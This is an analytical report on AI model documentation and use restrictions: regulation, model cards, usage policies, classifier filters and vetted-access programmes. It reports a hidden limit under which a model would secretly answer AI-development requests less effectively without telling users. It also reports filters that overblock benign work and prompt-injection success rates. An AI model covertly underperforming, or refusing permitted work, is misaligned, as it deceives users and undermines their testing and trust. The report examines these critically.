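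Article 53 has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers whose models were already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million, hundreds of times California's maximum for a single violation.

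#### Changing what a system is for

Under the AI Act, the "intended purpose" of an AI system is the use its provider intends for it, including the specific context and conditions of use, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. This is narrower than the intended uses on a model card, which may list dozens for one model. Whether a finished system is high-risk under the Act depends largely on its intended purpose.

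Under Article 25, a company that changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk, takes on the provider's duties for it. These duties include managing risk, preparing technical documentation and checking before use that the system conforms to the Act.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing risks and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but not drafting letters about home and travel claims. If an insurer bought a general office assistant to draft those letters and then, without changing its code, began using it to set premiums for health cover, the insurer would become the provider of a high-risk system.

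The original provider normally has to cooperate by supplying information and technical access. It escapes that duty if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence about prohibited uses can thus decide whether the insurer gets the documents it needs to comply, which is a good reason to read the restrictions before changing a system's purpose. (The rules for high-risk systems have their own timetable, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 to push back.)

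Fine-tuning can have a similar effect at the model level. If the insurer modified a model heavily enough to become the provider of the modified version, it would have its own documentation duties. The Code limits these duties to the modification, so the insurer would not have to document the original developer's work.

### Purchasing rules and earlier promises

No general federal law in the US requires these disclosures, but the government can demand them as a customer. In December 2025 the White House's budget office told federal agencies that buy large language models to obtain at least an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way for users to report problems, and a model, system or data card. The office wrote these rules to carry out an executive order against ideological bias in AI, not to show whether a model suits a given job. A private company could still copy the list into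 its own tenders and add the test results it wants.

Before any of these laws, developers had made promises that were in some ways more ambitious. In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would publicly report their models' capabilities, limitations and "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". The reports were to include significant performance limitations that affect which uses are appropriate. The G7 countries adopted nearly the same wording that October in the Hiroshima code of conduct. Under the code, reports should also be clear enough for deployers and users to interpret a model's output.

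Brookings, a think tank, describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability. That is fair for catastrophic risk, but for ordinary uses SB 53 requires less than developers promised in 2023. Those promises covered inappropriate uses and the performance limits that make them inappropriate, whereas SB 53 requires developers to disclose only intended uses and restrictions. For example, a developer could comply with SB 53 without warning customers that its model is weak in Finnish, a limit covered by the 2023 promises.

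### The Midas Project's allegation

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times that year, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026). This is the most prominent accusation under the law so far, and it does not concern intended uses.

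In May, OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires, its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The contents list includes risk tiers for cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Nolan and Forlini report that OpenAI committed to giving each new model a tier from one to three in every category. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but assigned no tiers in their system cards.

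OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explains how its existing practices align with specific regulations. The Midas Project objects that the older policy has no assessment for loss of control, so a reader can't simply translate results under one document into results under the other.

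The reported facts make it hard to dispute that the tiers are missing. Whether this is a violation depends on whether OpenAI's framework required it to publish tiers or only to assign them internally, and on whether its assessments under the older policy count as equivalent. The claim of a violation is a watchdog's accusation, not a finding by the attorney general.

A similar dispute had arisen in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project argued that OpenAI's policy required extra safeguards for the model. OpenAI replied that the policy required them only when high cyber risk was combined with an ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. It conceded that the policy's wording was "ambiguous".

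Both disputes concern catastrophic risk, so a company choosing a model for insurance letters would learn little from either. But they do show that a disclosure is enforceable when it is specific enough to check. Outsiders could check OpenAI's system cards for tiers because OpenAI had promised a specific number, from one to three. Nobody could similarly check a developer whose stated intended use was "general assistance".

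### Are light duties worth having?

Supporters of light disclosure duties argue that AI changes too fast for detailed rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (Bailey, American Enterprise Institute, 2026) therefore calls mandated transparency the right starting point. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends SB 53 on similar grounds. It argues that companies have much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. That evidence can then inform better laws.

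The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, includes New York's law in a list of bad AI legislation that it associates with "mountains of paperwork" and unclear reporting requirements. This criticism is unconvincing for intended uses and restrictions, because a developer can write seven short items in an afternoon and would publish most of them anyway.

The more serious worry is that such duties encourage boilerplate. A developer gains nothing under SB 53 by being specific about intended uses, and customers and lawyers can more easily use specific statements against it. Companies might even learn from the Midas dispute to promise less, since OpenAI would have faced no complaint about missing tiers if it had left tiers out of its framework. OpenAI argued in August that California's rules should go beyond reporting, according to Fortune (2026), though it was talking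 about serious risks.

The argument that technology changes quickly supports light disclosure duties much better for benchmarks than for intended uses. If legislators had written a list of required benchmarks into SB 53 in 2025, some of those tests would probably be too easy by now to tell the best models apart. A duty to state which uses and languages the developer had and had not tested would not become outdated in the same way. It would also take the developer little work, because the developer already has this information at release.

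## What do leading developers write about intended uses and restrictions?

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI describe what a new model is for in a sentence or two, or in the sales copy of a launch page. Each keeps most of its usage rules in a policy that covers all its models. Our insurer could therefore read a model's stated uses in a minute, but would need much longer to find the limits specific to that model, because developers often put them under a safety heading or leave them in an older model's card.

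### Google's Gemini cards

The "Intended Usage and Limitations" section of the Gemini 3 Pro card has three short paragraphs. The first gives the recommended uses. Google DeepMind lists known limitations in the second, including hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), occasional slowness or timeouts, and a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, when the model's training data largely ends. Google describes hallucinations as a general limitation of such models, so readers can't tell whether Gemini 3 Pro hallucinates more or less often than its rivals.

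Google reported more specific weaknesses elsewhere in the card. The steep drop in the model's score on very long inputs appears only among the benchmark results. Google mentions "possible degradation in multi-turn conversations" in a list of safety risks, two pages after the known limitations. An insurer planning a chatbot for claimants would want to know about this risk and would reasonably expect to find it under "Known Limitations".

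In the third paragraph, on acceptable usage, Google rules out illicit activities, misinformation, systems that compromise the security of other people's services, and systems that engage in sexually explicit, violent or hateful activities. It notes that its Prohibited Use Policy already covers all of these.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), a newer card from September, presents the model as a cheaper way to run general-purpose agents at scale. Its examples are software engineering, agent tasks and "complex knowledge workflows". The limits are somewhat more informative here. Google warns that the model may use more tokens at higher effort settings, which matters to customers who pay by the token. It also gives a knowledge cutoff of March 2026 in some fields and January 2025 in others, but doesn't name the fields. If a regulator had changed the rules on travel claims in the autumn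 of 2025, the insurer would have to test whether the model's answers reflected the change.

The finding most relevant to the insurer is in the card's safety section, where Google reports that safety performance in languages other than English "regressed slightly" from the previous model, by 5.4 percentage points in an automated test. Google's staff reviewed the flagged answers and judged that the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. The test checks whether the model follows Google's content rules, so it doesn't show how well the model writes Finnish. But the result suggests that the insurer shouldn't assume a new version behaves equally well in every language.

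Google can be much more precise when it writes for programmers. *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, a reference page for developers, marks each function as supported or not supported. For example, the model can't generate images or audio, and a request for the "minimal" thinking setting returns an error. If a programmer gets one of these details wrong, their software will fail at once and they will complain. Vague statements of intended uses don't cause such visible failures, which may be partly why they stay vague.

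Google's descriptions also change between models in ways that are hard to interpret. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) include "multi-week enterprise processes" among the suggested uses. The corresponding phrase in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) is "enterprise workflows". Google probably just shortened the wording, since Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 65.3% on a test of long software engineering tasks and its predecessor scored 48.6%. But a customer with a long project might conclude from the change that the newer model was worse at long jobs.

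Descriptions of the Gemini 4 series are even broader. Google Cloud's *Google models* recommends Gemini 4 Argon for "deep work in complex, real-world tasks" in coding, finance, law, cybersecurity, science and other domains. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) offers that model to developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers.

### Following the references to their end

In July 2026 Google released a model that helps robots understand their surroundings. Under "Known Limitations", its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model on which Google built this one. That card refers them to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), which refers them to the card for Gemini 3 Pro. Only the last card states that the model may hallucinate and may sometimes be slow or time out.

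Google wrote those words about a different model, eight months before it released the robotics model. They don't cover robot-specific problems such as misjudging a distance. Slowness is a nuisance in a chatbot but could be dangerous in a robot that has to stop before it hits someone. The robot maker would need to know how often the model slows down and for how long.

The route from Gemini 3.8 Flash is longer. A reader who wants to know its acceptable uses passes through six cards before reaching the policy:

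| Card | Published | Limits stated on the card itself | Reference for acceptable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | General limits, token use, split knowledge cutoff | Gemini 3.7 Flash card |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | General limits, split knowledge cutoff | Gemini 3.6 Flash card |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | General limits, cutoff of March 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash card |
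| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | None | Gemini 3 Flash card |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | None | Gemini 3 Pro card |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | General limits, cutoff of January 2025 | Google's Prohibited Use Policy |

The first of these references names the wrong model. Under "Acceptable Usage" on the 3.8 card, Google DeepMind tells readers where to find the acceptable uses of Gemini 3.7 Flash, so strictly speaking the section makes no statement about 3.8. This probably has no practical effect, since the same policy applies to both models, but it suggests that nobody reconsidered the section for the new model.

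The knowledge cutoffs are a more serious problem. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.6 Flash gives March 2026 without qualification. The card for the next model, which builds on 3.6 Flash, adds that the model's knowledge may end in January 2025 in some fields. The same was probably true of 3.6 Flash, in which case its customers had relied on a date that was too late for those fields.

Referring to earlier cards makes sense for Google because it saves work and prevents small contradictions between cards. According to the dates in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of everything it has documented, the cards for 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash came out within about six weeks. References work well for facts that carry over between models, such as the type of chip Google used for training. Weaknesses carry over less reliably, because developers retrain a model to change what it does well and badly.

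Because of these references, editing one card can also change the meaning of many others. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* relies on the Gemini 3 Pro card too, for both limits and acceptable use. If Google revised the acceptable uses on the Gemini 3 Pro card, it would in effect revise them for at least seven other models without editing their cards.

In the robotics card, in addition to the general rules, Google DeepMind forbids customers to use these models for safety-critical work, such as healthcare and transportation, or wherever a malfunction could foreseeably lead to death, injury or property damage. This restriction is useful because a company can check its plans against it and, since Google gives the reason, can also judge cases that Google didn't list.

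### Anthropic's Transparency Hub

Anthropic publishes short summaries of its models on its Transparency Hub website. In the 2 October version, Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Haiku 5.5 as a small, fast model for "high-volume work like summarization, subagents, and browser use" (a subagent does part of a job for another AI agent). It considers Claude Sonnet 5.5 strongest at everyday tasks with a clear scope, fixing bugs, and producing polished documents, slides and spreadsheets. For Claude Opus 5.5, its leading model in that release, it reports only that early testers saw large improvements on "their most complex work".

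The insurer could use the first two descriptions, and might choose Haiku to summarise claim files and Sonnet to draft the letters. The description of Opus names no task. Anthropic can sell its largest model as the best, but it has to explain why anyone should buy a smaller one, so it says what the smaller one is good at.

Under "Acceptable Uses", the entry for each of these models has the same four words: "See our Usage Policy". That policy has three layers:

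- **Bans that apply to everyone.** Anthropic's examples on the hub include writing malware and spreading false information about how to vote.
- **Conditions for high-risk uses.** These are the rules on human review and disclosure that the insurer has to follow when the model recommends refusing a claim.
- **Special cases.** Here Anthropic sets extra rules for particular kinds of product, such as chatbots for the public and services for minors.

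This arrangement works well for a reader who already knows what the product will do. The insurer can check that nothing it plans is banned, see that insurance is listed as a high-risk use, and then find out whether a chatbot for claimants would add requirements. It can do this before choosing a Claude model.

But some restrictions do depend on the model, and the hub puts these in its part on severe risks, under "RSP Evaluations" (RSP is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy). Anthropic explains there that the safeguards on Opus 5.5 also limit access to biology research capabilities that people could use for good or harm. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have narrower safeguards, so a vaccine laboratory might get answers from Sonnet that the more capable Opus would refuse. A laboratory that read only the model descriptions and the acceptable uses would have no reason to expect this, and might well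 pay more for the less useful model.

The safety summaries also describe specific weaknesses. Anthropic tested whether attackers could take over its models by hiding instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or web page. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Haiku 5.5 in 7.1% of cases overall, but in 24.4% when the model operated a computer through its screen. The overall figure for Opus 5.5 was 1.0%. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra protections in its products. It recommends Haiku for browser use, among other purposes, and browser use often involves working through a screen, so the 24.4% figure should be considered alongside that recommendation.

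### OpenAI's launch page and system card

OpenAI describes the uses of its models mainly in its marketing. Its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, is more concrete than a Google model card. OpenAI says the model can fill in online forms, update customer records, organise a calendar, analyse scientific data, and produce documents that follow a company's templates. The last use is close to what the insurer needs. The page also includes a testimonial from Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, praising the model for pointing out unsupported assumptions in legal work. This is encouraging for claim letters, but OpenAI chose the testimonial, which gives no figures.

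The launch page also describes limits that the insurer couldn't find in OpenAI's general policy. OpenAI warns that its safety checks can sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but the task stops in the API, which the insurer's own software would use to access the model. If the insurer ran 300 letters overnight, it would therefore need a way to detect unfinished ones. At launch, OpenAI also left the model switched off for enterprise customers until their administrators enabled it.

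OpenAI also limits cybersecurity work. It permits secure code review and patching, but the model refuses more advanced tasks, such as writing a program to prove that attackers could exploit a flaw. OpenAI planned to relax this restriction within weeks for defensive work. A launch page is a poor place to state a temporary restriction, because a security company that reads the page three months later can't tell whether the restriction still applies.

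OpenAI's accompanying *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with seven points about safety, from cyber capabilities to the protection of users under 18. None of them covers the kinds of work the model suits. The insurer would need the launch page for intended uses, the system card for safety tests, the usage policies for prohibited uses, and the business terms for its own responsibilities.

The system card is much better than Google's cards in one respect, though, because it begins with a dated change log. On 22 September, for example, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a set of health tests because it had configured the earlier runs wrongly. A hospital that had saved the original card on 3 September could see from the log that those scores were out of date. Google warns that it may update its cards, and its index gives the date of the latest update, but neither the cards nor the index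 lists what changed.

### Models that anyone can download

A developer that releases a model's weights can't rely on the same mix of policy and account terms, because customers may run the model without dealing with the developer. Google releases Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, an open model, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't list prohibited uses. The model card covers suitable tasks and gives the number of languages as more than 140, which the Gemini cards discussed here don't do.

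Companies other than the developer also write cards for a model. NVIDIA's card for Gemma 4 summarises the uses described in Google's card and adds practical limits. The 31B model accepts videos of up to 60 seconds at one frame per second. Customers can also choose how many tokens the model uses for an image, and NVIDIA recommends high settings for reading documents or small print and low settings for captions. An insurer that used a low setting for scanned claim forms might blame the model for errors caused by the setting.

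### The documents side by side

The differences are clearest in four models that companies can use through an API. The entries for GPT-6 Astra draw on both the launch page and the opening of the system card.

| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini Robotics ER 2 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named uses | Software engineering, agent tasks, complex knowledge work | Visual, spatial and temporal reasoning for robots | Everyday tasks with a clear scope, bug fixes, documents, slides, spreadsheets | Computer tasks, professional documents, coding, science, secure code review |
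| Named unsuitable uses | None | Safety-critical work, which Google also forbids | None | None |
| Specific known limits | Higher token use at high effort; older knowledge in some fields | Only linked | Slightly more wrong answers to factual questions than Sonnet 5, reported under safety | Safety checks can stop legitimate work |
| Languages | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Restrictions | Only linked | One stated, others linked | Linked; weapons safeguards described under safety | Refusal of advanced cyber tasks stated; general rules in a separate policy |
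| Version history | Dates only | Dates only | One date for the whole page | Dated change log |

Our insurer learns least from the row for languages. California requires frontier developers to publish the languages a new model supports, so where that law applies, the developer has to put the list on another page. The row for unsuitable uses has only one entry, which is a ban. None of these documents contains a warning like the one OpenAI once gave about GPT-2. Developers still admit that their models make mistakes, but they leave customers to work out which uses are unsuitable as a result.

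### Versions and products without a card of their own

Sometimes developers release a model without a model card. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to disclose appropriate and inappropriate uses of its models. Fortune (2025) reported the following April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. A spokesperson called the card "forthcoming" on 2 April, but Google had still not published it a week later. Google later published the card, which its index lists as updated in June 2025.

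A less obvious gap arises when a developer sells several versions of a model but documents only one. Earlier in 2026, critics wrote that OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 Pro with no system card. Readers replied that OpenAI had published a card for GPT-5.4, but that card covered GPT-5.4 Thinking, not Pro, and the critics reworded their post to make this clear. Even people who follow system cards closely misunderstood each other about this, so a purchasing department can easily assume that a card for one version covers the other.

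Developers can reasonably reply that a premium version is often the same model with more computing power for each answer, so most of the original card still applies. How much that card leaves out depends on what the extra computing power does. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* describes a version that spent longer on hard problems and scored 60.7% on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 31.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A customer who had only the Gemini 2.5 Pro card would have badly underestimated Deep Think, and a regulator interested in dangerous abilities could have made the same mistake.

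Google gave that version its own card, with its own intended uses. For Gemini 3 Pro, it treated Deep Think as an optional mode and covered it in the main card. Google DeepMind states there that safety tests in Deep Think mode gave results consistent with those for the ordinary model. This is a sensible compromise for safety, since readers can learn from a sentence or two that somebody checked. It would be better still if Google also stated which tasks justify the extra cost.

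Specialised versions of a model need more than a one-sentence description. Google Cloud offers a "Cyber Permissive" version of Gemini 4 Argon for defensive security work, but only to customers on an approved list. By October, Google DeepMind's index had an entry for Argon but none for this version. The two versions differ in what they will do for a customer, so an accurate statement of one version's restrictions is likely to be wrong for the other.

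The second gap concerns agent products, which combine a model with tools and permission to act. OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots, run on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI documented them in an appendix that it added to the Astra system card on 29 September, 26 days after publishing the card. Outside catalogues have also had to rely on model documents. The 2025 edition of the AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, refers readers to the Gemini 2.5 Pro card for the benchmark performance of Google's Gemini agent.

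An appendix avoids repeating what OpenAI has already written about the model. But a company deciding whether to give an always-on agent access to its systems has different questions from one choosing a model to draft letters. It needs to know which accounts the agent can reach, which actions require a person's approval, and what happens to an unfinished job when a safety check stops it. To find the appendix, it also has to know that dots run on Astra. If OpenAI later moves dots to another model, the appendix will be attached to the wrong model's card.

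### One policy for every model

A developer has good reasons to have a single usage policy. Fraud is just as wrong with a small model as with a large one. Google's index lists 28 cards for Gemini models, and if each had its own list of bans, Google would have to update 28 documents whenever it changed a rule. A single policy also helps customers. For example, an insurer that sends simple claims to a cheap model and difficult ones to an expensive model has only one set of rules to learn, and doesn't have to repeat its legal review every time it switches.

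Google Cloud's *Responsible AI* guidance makes customers responsible for following more than one policy: the cloud service's Acceptable Use Policy, the Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy and any terms specific to the service they use. The guidance also has its own account of model limitations, so someone who reads only the model cards and the policy they refer to won't have seen everything Google says about limits.

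The bigger problem is that a general policy has no place for facts about one model, such as that Opus 5.5 restricts some biology research or that a robotics model is unfit for a hospital. Unsuitable uses don't fit naturally there either, because the policy is meant to list what the developer forbids. When the "Acceptable Uses" field on a model card only links to the policy, these facts appear in the safety chapters or are left out.

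Google's robotics card avoids this by linking to the general policy and then adding the restrictions specific to the model. Anthropic could do the same for Opus 5.5 with one sentence about biology, and OpenAI could list the cyber tasks that Astra refuses and the date it last checked the list.

The Gemini 3 Pro card dates from November 2025, but its link leads to Google's current policy, which may differ from the one in force when Google wrote the card. The card therefore won't be enough if the insurer ever has to show which rules applied when it approved its letter-drafting tool. The insurer should save a dated copy of the policy on the day it makes that decision.

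## How do use restrictions take effect, and can a deployer see them?

The insurer can check a saved copy of the usage policy to see what it agreed to, but the policy won't show what will happen when a request touches a restricted subject. Depending on how the developer enforces the restriction, the model may answer as usual, refuse, return an error, or hand the request to a weaker model.

| Means of restriction | What gives it force | What the deployer notices when it applies |
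|---|---|---|
| Policy or contract term | The customer's compliance, and the developer's power to end access | Nothing, unless the developer objects |
| Licence on downloadable weights | The customer's compliance, and the courts | Nothing |
| Trained refusal | The model's training | A reply that declines the request |
| Filter that blocks | A separate system that checks requests or answers | An error, ideally with a reason |
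| Filter that redirects | The same kind of system, with a weaker model behind it | An answer from the weaker model, ideally with a notice |
| Access for vetted users only | The developer's checks on who the customer is | A rejected application, or a model missing from the account |

### Terms, licences and refusals

Policy and contract terms don't change what the model writes. If an insurer broke Anthropic's policy by letting a model refuse claims without human review, the model could write the same letters for it as for a competitor that complied. So a deployer can't tell from a working product whether its use is permitted.

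Contract terms can also differ between customers. In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense had a public dispute over contractual limits on military and surveillance use. A government department can contest a term that an insurer would have to accept. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, by the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, treats the dispute as a sign that governments will eventually want AI to be either under their control or open. The public policy that other deployers see may not match what a developer has agreed with a particular customer.

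With open-weight models, the developer usually can't see licence breaches or cut off access, because customers run the model themselves. Refusals trained into the model come with the download, but filters on the developer's servers do not. A company that wants filters has to add its own, but it then knows what they block.

A trained refusal arrives as ordinary text, in the same form as a finished letter. The insurer's software might file it as one unless something checks for refusals. Filters can be easier to handle because they can return a code that software recognises.

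### One model in two configurations

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic first released one model as both Fable, for everyone, and Mythos, for vetted users. At launch, only a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers could use Mythos 5. Fable has additional classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect certain subjects and stop the main model from answering. The subjects listed in the system card are cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts at distillation (copying a model's abilities by training on its output), and work that could accelerate frontier AI development.

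What happens next depends on how the customer reaches the model. In Anthropic's own apps, Fable 5 passes the request to the latest Opus model, which was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch, and the user sees which model answered. In the main API, the request fails by default, and the customer's software receives a reason with a category. The customer can then try another model. Customers can also turn on automatic fallback, and the response then records the switch.

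At launch, Anthropic made Fable fall back on most requests related to biology and chemistry. Our insurer's travel claims contain many medical reports, so a request to draft a letter about food poisoning might have returned an error or, with fallback turned on, a letter written by Opus 4.8. The insurer could handle either if it logged which model wrote each letter and tested both models. But if it had bought its drafting tool from a software company, that company would have received the notice of the switch, and the insurer would have known only if the company passed it on.

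Anthropic also required 30-day retention of all traffic on Fable's class of model, whatever its subject, so that it could detect misuse and study false alarms. An insurer that had promised claimants that no supplier would store their medical details couldn't have used Fable in June. By September, Anthropic was offering eligible customers an exemption.

#### How often the filters get it wrong

Anthropic admitted at launch that the classifiers were stricter than ideal and would sometimes catch harmless requests. It accepted this to release the model sooner. On average, the classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions.

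That figure counts both justified and mistaken blocks, so it isn't an error rate. It is also an average over all kinds of customers. If the insurer ran 300 letters overnight as separate sessions, 5% would be 15 letters, but medical claims might trigger the classifiers far more often than that, and claims for burst pipes hardly ever.

Anthropic later narrowed the filters. According to its announcement of the September version, *Made with Fable 5.1*, the biology classifiers now trigger 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, described the change more broadly as a cut of about 85% in biology blocks, with virology and toxicology still barred. The narrower description matters to a drug company because Anthropic still sends questions about life sciences research and development to Opus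 models.

The insurer can't convert an 85% reduction into a number of letters without knowing how many the old filter stopped. If the old filter stopped 200 of every 1,000 medical letters, the new one would stop 30. If the old one stopped 20, the new one would stop 3, and the insurer could probably deal with those by hand.

The cybersecurity figure is harder to interpret because the same announcement describes it in two ways. Anthropic first reports 60% fewer false positives, then tells users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Interventions can fall because a filter makes fewer mistakes or because the developer allows more uses. Both happened here, since Anthropic also began to let Fable look for software vulnerabilities.

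The September system card has better evidence. Anthropic sampled cybersecurity-related traffic from two older models, had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, and measured how many of them each model's filters would block. Fable 5.1's filters blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's, but more than those of Claude Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. This is close to what a security team needs to know, although the team's own work may differ from the sample. A team that does only defensive work might reasonably choose the less capable Opus 5 because its filters block less of that work.

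#### Where the cybersecurity line runs

In July, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should and shouldn't block, in four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (breaking into a system to find its weaknesses), writing exploits | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
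| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, applying patches, analysing logs | Allow, apart from false alarms |

Anthropic calls the deliberate overblocking a "safety margin". The model accepts a request only if it looks clearly safe, which reduces the number of dangerous requests it accepts. The choice is defensible, and Anthropic was unusually open about it. But the third category is hard to plan around, because a company whose task falls there knows only that the model may or may not do it.

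One of the July rules was also hard for customers to apply. Anthropic wanted to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models couldn't find, but a customer looking for bugs can't know in advance whether another model would have found them. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a simpler rule based on a distinction any programmer can make. The model may look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, where attackers more often have to look.

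The fallback model changed too. In benchmark tests of Fable 5.1, Opus 4.8 took over the blocked cybersecurity tasks in most cases, while Opus 5 took over the biology tasks. A customer who remembered from the June card that Fable falls back to the most recent Opus model would have been wrong about cybersecurity. (The switch also affects how to read Fable's benchmark scores.)

### The limit that users couldn't see

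Anthropic's original limit on AI development work would "not be visible to the user", according to its 9 June system card, as quoted by Interconnects. Anthropic wrote that when Fable detected a request aimed at frontier AI development, it would keep answering, but less effectively, rather than fall back to another model. Possible methods included changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity, or lightly retraining it.

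Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Anthropic gave two reasons for having a limit. First, it worried about helping other developers build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this risk was. Second, its terms already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical limit would also hold back the people most willing to break those terms.

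Criticism began within hours. Lambert accepted that Anthropic could openly block cybersecurity and biology requests, though he found it frustrating. He objected to a model that became less capable without notice, so that he could no longer trust it in his own field. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI safety was an excuse for monopolistic behavior. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else.

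Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, suggested that the limit would mean worse help for people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. This probably overstates its scope, since Anthropic said the limit targeted work such as building the infrastructure to train large models. But a cancer researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether the limit was the cause.

On 10 June Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limit visible. Its explanation, reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), was that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It could aim an invisible one more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic now considered choosing the invisible safeguard "the wrong tradeoff".

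The next day Anthropic revised the system card. The limit stayed, but flagged requests would now go to an Opus model, with a notice to the user, or return a reason in the API. Willison welcomed the visibility but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category.

Anthropic's engineering argument deserves some weight, because a visible filter that stops more harmless requests inconveniences more people. But a customer who hits a hidden limit may act on a bad answer, when a visible filter would have let them switch to another model. A hidden limit also undermines the customer's own testing. A company comparing three models for work on training infrastructure might have concluded that Fable was bad at it and rejected the model for good.

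The 0.03% figure is a share of all requests, and the share could be much higher for a single company. Out of a million requests, 0.03% is 300. If a small AI company sent 1,000 of that million, including all 300, it would get weakened answers to 30% of its requests.

Making the limit visible addressed the charge of sabotage, but not Howard's complaint about power. The revised card's contents list still has a heading that refers to "competitive use safeguards", which fits the critics' account better than Anthropic's. The heading doesn't prove that competition was the motive. The limit serves both Anthropic's safety concern and its commercial interest, so its design can't show which mattered more.

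### Access for vetted users

A customer whose legitimate work triggers Fable's filters can apply for a more permissive configuration, Mythos, which still has some safeguards. Under Anthropic's life sciences programme, researchers get biology safeguards designed for professional work, while all other safeguards stay in place. Anthropic developed this programme with the US government and had enrolled only its first participants by September.

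The programme for security work has more detailed rules. Since 6 October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |
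| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Number of users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Every tier still bans some activities, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and election interference. Anthropic also warns that its filters may block some work that a tier allows. It lists the evidence it wants from applicants, so they can judge their chances. A penetration testing firm needs one proof in its own name, such as an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A small firm without any of these can instead show, among other things, two certified testers and a business registration at least a year old. A newer firm would fail that requirement, however skilled its testers, and would have to find a creditable vulnerability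 or wait.

Our insurer's security team could probably use Defense Access to investigate an attack on the insurer's own network. If the insurer hired an outside firm to investigate, the firm would need its own place in the programme and a separate approval for client work. Anthropic approves services in which the firm's staff operate the model and the client receives only finished, reviewed work. It also accepts applications for some defensive products if customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet approve products that let customers prompt the model, so a software company can't launch a security chatbot on Mythos, even if the company itself qualifies for the programme.

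Approval can also fail to take effect for administrative reasons. On most products, an administrator has to assign the access to particular people or workspaces. In the API console, every administrator counts toward the user limit for the two higher tiers, and an organisation that exceeds the limit loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit. A tester might therefore blame the model for sudden refusals that began because a colleague added a 76th user.

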